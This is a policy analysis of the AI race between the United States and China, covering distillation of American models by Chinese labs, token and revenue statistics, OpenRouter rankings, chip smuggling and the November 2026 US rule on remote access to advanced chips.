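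American developers describe distillation by Chinese companies as an organised business. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, where a new account immediately replaced any that Anthropic closed. CNAS reports that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Google found more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract a model's reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

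By CNAS's figures, dividing the tokens from Claude equally among the three companies would give each 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion in the data set DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS therefore exaggerates when it writes that each share would exceed that data set "by orders of magnitude". Lambert still thinks that the roughly 100 billion tokens MiniMax may have collected could meaningfully improve a model.

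The White House's science office accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale campaigns" in April 2026, and Anthropic published further allegations in September. China's commerce ministry then said that the American government's charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Some Chinese researchers have been more candid, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that the country's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

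Nobody outside these companies can measure how much distillation helped them. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American answers and once without. CNAS points out that analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which could be because they copied those skills or because their developers concentrated on the skills that earn money.

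OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. The newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, according to Chinese researchers, text from the newest American models carries a kind of statistical fingerprint, and suspicious accounts get weaker answers. Weaker answers are a clever defence because the copier may not notice them until after training.

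The defences have not stopped distillation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by late October two new Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, had reportedly benefited from distilling it. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) carries Reuters' account, which is based on The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*. Many Chinese developers then turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

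A developer can see only the traffic on its own servers, but a company distilling its model can spread queries across OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts with the companies whose models it hosts. CNAS adds that once one Chinese company has trained a good student model, others can distil from that model. The only sure defence is to withhold the best models from the public, but that would also cost American companies sales.

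The crackdown appears to be slowing some companies. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay.

### The nine-month estimate

In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became completely impossible. The estimate comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*, as summarized by Parekh. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) repeats it in a headline but adds no independent support.

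These researchers know better than any outsider how much their models depend on American ones, but their forecast comes from an office discussion and assumes a total cutoff that has not happened. If they are right, distillation accounts for three to six months of China's position. That is enough to matter when a new model can find software flaws that no earlier one could, but China would keep most of its ability without distillation. The forecast will be hard to check, because new American limits on rented chips took effect in November and could also widen the gap. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China could build with its own compute, talent and data from what it derives from the United States. They put both distillation and smuggled chips in the second category, and think distillation deserves particular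 attention because its influence may be large and the United States can act to limit it.

A longer delay could also make the follower's AI more expensive to run, because the leader has had more time to make models of the same ability cheaper. If the compute needed per task falls threefold a year and the follower starts out needing as much as the leader first did, a six-month delay multiplies the gap in instances by about 1.7, and a nine-month delay by about 2.3. A tenfold gap in chips would then become a 17-fold or 23-fold gap in instances at that level of ability. This is close to a worst case for the follower, since a latecomer can often skip the expensive early versions, as DeepSeek did with R1.

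## What records of AI use show

In June 2026 China reported more than 500 trillion tokens a day, several times as many as any American company has disclosed, even though it has far fewer chips than the United States. Much of the difference may come from what each side counts and how much computation each token takes.

### China's token count

China's models handled about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). In between, daily use passed 30 trillion tokens in June 2025, according to National Data Administration figures in TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025), and reached 100 trillion at the end of that year. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that daily use was above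 500 trillion by June 2026.

The count had grown by 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so growth of more than 250 percent in the second looks suspicious. A change of definition probably explains most of the jump. *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), gives two figures for June, 175 trillion for the core that officials monitor and 500 trillion for a broader measure of the industry. On the narrower measure, second-quarter growth was 25 percent, which fits the earlier trend. Guancha doesn't explain where the 175 trillion comes from, and Chinese media mostly repeat the larger number. In mid-November, state television was still presenting 500 trillion as the latest figure, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026).

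ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported 180 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models in June. That is more than the narrower total for all of China, so that total must leave out some of what ByteDance counts.

### Comparison with American companies

The most careful comparison with American companies is *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). Google has published token counts for all its products together and separate counts for its API alone, the paid connection through which other companies' software uses its models.

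| Company | Tokens per day | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, June 2026 | 180 trillion | Doubao models, probably in all uses |
| Google, mid-2026 | 107 trillion | All Google products |
| Google, second quarter of 2026 | 32 trillion | API only |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | 22 trillion | API only |

If ByteDance's definition is as broad as Google's wider one, ByteDance handles about 1.7 times as many tokens as Google. The ratio would be more than 5 if ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens were compared with Google's API alone, so the choice of definition affects the ratio more than the real difference between the companies does.

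Nobody publishes a token total for the United States. Google's broad figure and the figure for OpenAI's API add up to 129 trillion tokens, but this leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. China may well process more tokens than the United States, but these figures are too incomplete to confirm it.

### Why tokens are a poor unit of work

Epoch AI's estimates for a day of human work ranged from 240,000 to 8 million tokens. At those rates, 500 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 62 million to 2.1 billion people, the upper figure being larger than China's population.

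One reason is that a token counts the same whichever model processes it. *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍* (宋, 2026) reports that Tencent's Hy4 flash, which developers use heavily, has only 12 billion active parameters. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion, so a GPT-5 token would take between 4 and 25 times as much arithmetic as a Hy4 flash token. Small models attract most of the traffic, though China also has very large ones. *210万亿Token！全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席* (宋, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters in total.

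Reused input inflates the count further. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose it takes 20 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens. The model receives 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last, for a total of 420,000. Only 40,000 are new, so the total overstates the new text by a factor of more than ten. The rest can stay in the KV cache and need much less computation. Tencent charges 0.5 yuan (about 7 cents) per million tokens of new input to Hy4 flash, but only 0.02 yuan per million for input it has already stored.

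Video also uses many tokens. According to Guancha, an everyday question takes about 1,000 tokens, a coding agent running all day takes 7 million, and one 90-second episode of an AI-made drama takes 5 to 10 million. National token totals don't show how much video or code a country produces.

Adding up companies' figures can also double-count tokens. When a customer uses a DeepSeek model on Alibaba's cloud, DeepSeek could count the tokens as use of its model and Alibaba as traffic on its servers. Huxiu raises the same problem across borders, where a token could be counted for the country that made the model, the one that ran it or the one that paid for its use.

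Even with consistent counting, more tokens do not necessarily mean more useful work. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, says in The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) that a typical exchange took about 10,000 tokens once reasoning models became common, and more than 50,000 in 2026. Some of the extra tokens go toward better answers or longer tasks. But a model that uses 50,000 tokens to reach the same answer as a model that uses 10,000 adds five times as much to the national total.

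Counts of users avoid some of these problems. Chinese AI apps had 499 million monthly users by May 2026, and Doubao alone had 382 million, according to TechNode's *China’s AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). The average user opened an app about three times a day, for about six minutes in total. A shortage of chips has plainly not prevented mass adoption. But at six minutes a day, most people are not delegating to AI much of the work that Heim's virtual employees are supposed to do.

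### Revenue

The United States is far ahead in revenue. Huxiu reported that by the end of July, annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was above $40 billion at OpenAI and about $65 billion at Anthropic. It was about $4 billion at ByteDance's model business and $1 billion at Zhipu, and MiniMax passed $800 million in August. The two American companies together were therefore earning about 18 times as much as the three Chinese ones.

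Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that this number counted sales through partners in full, and that the comparable figure was about $50 billion. Huxiu's figure for July fits the corrected series. But Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so its $65 billion is not directly comparable, and the ratio of 18 is somewhat too high. Halving Anthropic's revenue would still give a ratio of about 12.

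The comparison also leaves out Alibaba. Its AI cloud and compute services took in nearly 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion, from July to September, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). That is more than the other three Chinese companies would earn from models in a year. But a cloud company also earns money by renting out computing capacity, so a fair comparison would also include American cloud companies.

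Dividing ByteDance's $4 billion by a year of tokens at 180 trillion a day gives about 6 cents per million tokens. The figure is low partly because many of the tokens serve people who pay nothing. Tokens that bring in little revenue can still be valuable. A factory that pays 6 cents for an analysis benefits as much as one that pays a dollar for the same analysis, and competition among Chinese developers leaves more of the value with their customers. Revenue therefore probably overstates the American lead in useful work, while token counts understate it.

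### OpenRouter's rankings

Many claims about Chinese models overtaking American ones draw on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Chinese newspapers report its ranking every week and often call it global. For the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, 宋 put the use of Chinese models at 11.9 times that of American models, while 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, put it at 9.1 times.

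The two reporters used the same data, but 宋 added up the nine most popular models and 刘 also included the tenth, an American model with about 4 trillion tokens. Neither total includes the models further down the list, which handled 27 percent of the week's traffic. When analysts count nearly all the models, the gap is much smaller. Guancha reports that Chinese models had 65 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in September and American models 31 percent, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

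OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its 252 trillion tokens that week come to 36 trillion a day, about 7 percent of China's claimed total. In early July it handled only 46.7 trillion a week, just over 1 percent of that total (宋, 2026, *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六*). 刘 notes that the data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. The remaining traffic comes mainly from independent developers, who can switch to a cheaper model at once, so a single cheap model can greatly change the ranking. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 100 trillion tokens that week, about 40 percent of all OpenRouter's traffic.

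Even with a better sample, the ranking would not show which country's compute was used, because it records who made a model, not whose chips ran it. American clouds, for example, also host Chinese models.

OpenRouter is more useful for comparing what people pay. In September, Chinese models had 65 percent of the tokens but only 30 percent of the spending, so tokens from other models cost, on average, more than four times as much. The American lead is strongest in software. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending on coding in a November ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent, so Chinese developers also get some of the better-paid work.

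### A test on Chinese chips

A trial that Zhipu ran on OpenRouter in August bears more directly on national capacity. Before releasing its GLM-5.3-Flash model, Zhipu let developers try it there, and they used more than 23 trillion tokens in under a week, 20 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in that period. According to Huxiu, Zhipu said that Chinese chips handled every request. The operators of OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, said that capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day was available for testing.

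Zhipu therefore showed that Chinese chips can serve a popular model to developers around the world. It is less clear how many chips this took. If GLM-5.3-Flash uses 12 billion parameters per token, as Tencent's Hy4 flash does, serving 23 trillion tokens a week would take about 3,000 H100-equivalents at 30 percent utilisation, or 9,000 at 10 percent. Even the higher figure is only about 1 percent of the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips that ChinaTalk counted at the end of 2025.

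Under the same assumptions, serving 100 trillion tokens a day would take between 93,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents, or up to almost a third of those Chinese-made chips, though reused input would reduce the requirement. Huxiu treats the 100 trillion as evidence that Zhipu can use a cluster of that size. That capacity may exist, but the trial didn't demonstrate it, because the recorded traffic on OpenRouter was only about 3 trillion tokens a day.

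Another Chinese company, Meituan, has gone further by training a model on domestic hardware as well as running it there. It says LongCat-2.0 was the first model in China with more than a trillion parameters to go through both stages on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. An anonymous test version ranked fourth on OpenRouter in late June but disappeared from the ranking a week later when Meituan withdrew it, which is another reason to treat the weekly totals with caution.

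### Signs of shortage

Chinese developers seem to have less compute than they need to serve their customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions in July, days after the launch of Kimi K3 overwhelmed its capacity, TechNode reported. Zhipu's price rises earlier in the year also reflected a shortage of chips. In early November DeepSeek's service failed again, and the company put the average success rate at 91 percent, according to a Yicai headline. DeepSeek's outage is weaker evidence of a compute shortage than Moonshot's refusal of new subscribers, because faulty software can also cause outages.

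The shortage extends beyond these developers. *The PRC’s Token Economy Takes Shape*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, cites Chinese bank analysts who attribute a "compute shortage" and rising cloud prices to the spread of agents. Large internet companies have signed long-term agreements to secure capacity, according to 华尔街见闻's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*.

In November, state television advised getting more out of existing chips because new ones would not arrive soon enough. Its example was Mooncake, a Chinese system that uses one group of chips to read users' requests and another to write answers. The two jobs suit different hardware and slow each other down when they share a chip. 第一财经 reports that, with the same equipment, Mooncake can handle 75 percent more requests and has more than five times the throughput on long texts. American operators can also separate the two jobs.

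Tencent and Alibaba expected their supply of compute to get worse after the United States restricted remote access in November. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that "everyone is actually having less compute, advanced compute, to work with". He expected delays in training Tencent's next models, so his remark is about the quality of future models more than current service. Alibaba warned that the rules could affect its data centres abroad. But it had been increasing its investment, and its capital spending from July to September was 60 percent higher than a year earlier.

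American companies have also rationed AI use. In March 2025 OpenAI limited image generation in ChatGPT because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, "our GPUs are melting". Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its paid Claude plans that August, partly because some subscribers were running its coding agent around the clock. These episodes show that even a company in the country with the most chips can run short when a product becomes popular. They are older than the Chinese episodes and don't show which country has the worse shortage in late 2026.

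Rationing alone is therefore poor evidence of a national disadvantage. It shows that demand exceeds supply at the current price, which can happen with any amount of compute. To show a disadvantage, we would need to find that Chinese customers go without AI work that they would buy at the prices Americans pay.

Tencent was selling Hy4 flash for a few cents per million tokens in the same autumn that state television was describing a compute shortage. If every kind of compute were scarce, that price would be hard to explain except as a subsidy to win customers. Subsidy may be part of the explanation, as The Business Times describes a trade-off in which higher prices ration scarce computing power and protect profits, while lower ones attract customers and build market share. Another part may be that a small model needs little compute, whereas Moonshot ran out of capacity on a very large one.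 If so, China would be short of compute mainly for large models and long agent tasks, where its lack of the newest chips should also hurt most.

### Whether the tokens fit the chips

China's token count and chip count are hard to reconcile if every token takes the same amount of compute. The country's official AI compute reached 2,450 exaflops at the end of July 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). That equals about 2.5 million H100s if the total counts 16-bit operations. Dividing China's 500 trillion daily tokens among them gives 200 million tokens per chip per day. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates for OpenAI, 19 trillion tokens a day and chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, give only 17 million, so each chip in China would have to process almost twelve times as many tokens.

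China's chips could process 500 trillion tokens, but only because the average token in that count takes very little compute. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models could write, whereas China's total appears to count every token its models process, including input. In the 20-step agent example, counting reused input alone raised the total more than tenfold. Smaller models and a year of better software would widen the gap between the two figures further.

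The growth rates support this explanation. Between June 2025 and June 2026, China's official compute grew by a factor of 2.8. The token count grew about 17-fold on the broad measure, or 6-fold using the 175 trillion figure for 2026. Tokens per unit of compute therefore rose sixfold or twofold. Efficiency gains of about threefold a year, the estimate for open-weight models, easily explain a twofold rise. A sixfold rise needs something else, such as a broader definition or a shift to tokens that take less compute. Electricity use by China's internet data services rose by just over 40 percent in the same period of this year. Those services do much more than AI, but this increase is still hard to reconcile with close to 17 times as much AI work.

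The same two rates give very different estimates for the United States. Its 14.4 million H100-equivalents would process about 250 trillion tokens a day at OpenAI's 2025 rate and about 2,900 trillion at China's. The American total could be half of China's or nearly six times China's, depending on what one counts.

The records therefore don't contradict the chip counts, but they limit what we can conclude from them. A country with about an eighth of its rival's chips can still provide AI to hundreds of millions of people and process enormous volumes of routine work, some of it on its own chips. Heim's proportional gap in AI workers is more plausible for large models and long tasks, and American revenue and Moonshot's closed subscriptions are consistent with it. A direct test would require both countries to report how much computation they use to run models, which neither does.

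## What export controls and rented chips reveal

Changes in export rules indirectly test whether a follower can find compute elsewhere. Since 2022 the American government has repeatedly changed which chips Chinese companies may buy, and in November 2026 it limited which ones they may rent. After each earlier change, Chinese companies found other ways to get chips, mostly from foreign suppliers. The extra chips greatly narrowed the compute gap but never closed it.

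### Where China's compute came from

Chinese companies got some of their compute by buying chips before a ban took effect or buying chips that fell just outside its limits. In a RAND commentary, Heim blames errors in the 2022 limits for letting Nvidia sell China slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800, which he thinks enabled DeepSeek's rise. News of the limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked in July 2024, about five months before they took effect, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. Some blacklisted companies built bridges to facilities that were not on the blacklist to use the chipmaking equipment inside.

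In the largest failure Heim describes, TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) for Huawei, which had ordered them through a Chinese proxy company. Huawei needed them for its Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and Heim estimates that together they were equivalent to about 1 million H100s. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A 910C contains two dies, so 3 million dies would make 1.5 million 910Cs. At 0.77 of an H100 each, that comes to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents before subtracting faulty parts.

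ChinaTalk counted only 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips from all manufacturers at the end of 2025. Unless Huawei still had many of its Taiwanese-made dies in storage, those dies supplied most of the compute counted as Chinese-made.

The table adds up ChinaTalk's sources one at a time and compares the running total with the 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States.

| Sources available to Chinese companies, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | American lead |
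|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 31 to 1 |
| Adding Chinese-made chips, many with TSMC dies | 1.36 million | 11 to 1 |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 8 to 1 |
| Adding chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 5 to 1 |

Smuggling and renting together cut the American compute lead by half. Perfect enforcement would probably not have kept it at 11 to 1, because companies that could not smuggle or rent chips would have tried harder to buy or make them. Still, the premise that a follower has no other source of compute was plainly false in 2025. The weaker premise that a follower has much less compute holds, since China had a fifth of the American total even with all these sources open.

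### Smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling have risen sharply since Heim wrote in spring 2025, when even the highest were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each takes about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the cooling. ChinaTalk's central estimate of 452,000 is much lower, but it only runs to the end of 2025 and has an upper limit of 1.3 million.

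The best public evidence comes from customs records. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as Taiwanese in China's records and as a shipment to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that come through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain unless many contain AI chips.

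Nanos and colleagues put the minimum value of this trade at about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 220,000 chips. If all were Nvidia B200s, each about 2.3 times as powerful as an H100, they would equal 500,000 H100s, more than half of what Huawei will make this year.

Customs records can't prove that any particular server held restricted chips, and SemiAnalysis bases its larger estimate partly on private sources. It also thinks the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which these records would miss. Individual cases are also hard to confirm. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that a company called Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

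### Sales of the H20 and H200

Legal sales have depended on decisions in Washington and Beijing. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that August. In January 2026 it also opened the way for the more powerful H200. Under a notice in the Federal Register, officials now judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that chips for China won't take factory capacity from them, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments to China and Macau also may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

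*China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia received some licences but has since stopped shipping H200s to China. It also cites a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips would have increased the compute inside China by about a third, based on ChinaTalk's count.

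Beijing turned down a large amount of compute, which is hard to explain if compute decides everything. It has been urging companies to use Chinese chips, and may have judged that a guaranteed market for Huawei was worth a year or two of slower AI work. It may also have doubted that Washington would keep allowing the sales. Part of the compute gap in late 2026 is therefore China's choice. Beijing could reverse that choice faster than SMIC can build a factory, if Nvidia is still allowed and willing to sell.

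### The November 2026 rule

Renting was legal because American officials did not treat it as exporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network fell outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

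Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Officials will review applications case by case.

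The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and a data centre reaches the threshold with about 760 of them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate sites to keep renting 1 million H100-equivalents without licences.

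A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. So an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia, but the exemption does not let it rent large amounts of compute there to ByteDance.

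Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat gives an operator good reason to comply if it plans to buy more Nvidia chips, but less if it is content with the chips it has. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

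The rule leaves several gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. That would give them compute in ordinary times, but the American government could cut it off at any moment. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products that people see online. Companies such as ByteDance run these on a large scale, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or running a language model.

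Small sites are a more useful loophole for inference than for training. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, but each instance of a finished model can run on a handful of chips in one place, so a company could spread its instances over many sites, each below the threshold. The bureau partly anticipated this. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that sends each request to whichever site is free might meet that definition, while one that gives each site its own customers might not.

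### The first weeks

Chinese companies had been trying to rent more compute until the rule appeared. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters. This fits with Moonshot having stopped taking new subscribers in July, which *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) linked to a shortage of compute. As Heim's argument predicts, a follower with a popular, nearly competitive model was short of chips to run it.

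In the week of the announcement, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for about $7.19 an hour in November. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year or 800 for three years, both well above the new threshold.

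The uncertainty quickly affected suppliers and banks. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. According to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants have reportedly been trying to sell their chips. Some of these suppliers may be doing more than the rule requires, since they could apply for licences instead.

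Tencent expects delays to its next models, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might scale back its long-term target for data centre expansion. Moonshot may have more to lose. Cornelißen reports insiders' claims that chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, and that losing all foreign compute could lengthen the time between Moonshot's top models from six months to twelve or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

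The companies' warnings are mostly about new models, so less compute may hurt China's model quality as much as its deployment scale. Announcements alone are weak evidence for this, because American developers have reasons to welcome the conclusion and Chinese executives have reasons to blame delays on outside causes when they talk to investors.

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute, while ChinaTalk's count implies 36 percent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this overseas compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, though ChinaTalk thought it had already reached 1 million at the end of 2025. If the Institute is right and the rule stops all of that growth, China will miss out on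 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

A country that lost 30 percent of its compute once would regain it in under five months if its remaining sources grew as fast as world sales of AI compute, which have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. But renting was supposed to be China's fast-growing source, and the rule could slow the growth of China's compute for years.

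A few weeks of evidence is too little to settle this. Existing data centres can go on serving Chinese customers until February, so the companies are still reacting mainly to what they expect. American developers also began their crackdown on distillation in September, and Chinese chipmakers were expected to run out of stockpiled memory during 2026. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, it will be hard to tell whether the rule, the crackdown or the memory shortage was responsible. Rental prices inside and outside China after February, and the number of licences Washington grants, would be better evidence. If the rule makes compute scarcer, the same chip should cost more to rent in China than elsewhere, and the difference should last.

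### Replacing foreign chips

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories and packaging companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Biren, a designer in Shanghai, has replaced the relevant components and services with Chinese alternatives or its own. Two competitors, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, said that production was going to plan. But shares in Biren, Iluvatar and another designer, MetaX, fell to their lowest levels since listing before recovering slightly.

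Switching suppliers does not create factory capacity, because Biren and its competitors only design chips and rely on the same Chinese factories as Huawei to make them. SMIC is already running at 98 percent of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers have to wait more than a year for the newest chips, according to Benjamin Ho of Maybank, whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. The waiting times are better evidence of a shortage than the 98 percent figure, which probably includes factories that make older types of chips and so does not measure how much more AI hardware SMIC could produce.

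Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, by Wang's estimate. If Chinese companies supplied all of the rest, they would have to sell 2.2 times as much to replace Nvidia, even if demand didn't grow.

The shortage will probably hurt start-ups more than large companies. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best because they invested early in data centres at home, while Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these competitors. China could then have fewer independent developers even if its total compute kept growing. Heim thinks a variety of leading companies is one of the main benefits of more compute.

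The restrictions could have the opposite effect in the long term. Experts quoted by AFP expect them to reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own (Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026)). Chinese developers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips will have to adapt their software to Huawei's, and each one that does makes Huawei's chips more useful to the next. But Chinese companies have had a strong reason to do this since 2022, and in 2025 they still bought more from Nvidia than from all other suppliers combined, so a lack of motivation was evidently not the main obstacle.

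### Chinese models on other countries' chips

Chips abroad can also run Chinese open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, for people outside China. The November rule does not stop this, because it applies to compute for Chinese companies, not to Chinese models.

American companies already use such models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on this, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. They call the practice a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work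 and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models as a replacement.

A list of well-known companies does not show how much American AI work depends on Chinese models. OpenRouter's figures give some idea of how popular Chinese models are with independent developers, but they probably overstate how popular the models are in the whole market.

An American company that runs a Chinese model adds to the American AI workforce, not to China's. If the Chinese model needs only a third as much chip time as the American one it replaces, the company can run three times as many instances on the same hardware, so China has made American compute more productive.

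Suppose an American customer pays an American developer $100 for AI work, and the developer keeps $70 after paying $30 for chips. The customer then switches to a Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud, which charges $40 for the same work and has the same chip costs. The customer saves $60, the cloud company earns $10, and the American developer loses $70. The United States as a whole is no poorer, and the Chinese developer gets nothing. But the American developer has $70 less to spend on research and chips. If this happened on a large scale, it could weaken the companies that keep American models ahead, and customers would probably not spend their savings on AI research.

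| Arrangement | Who gets the AI work | Who earns money from it | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
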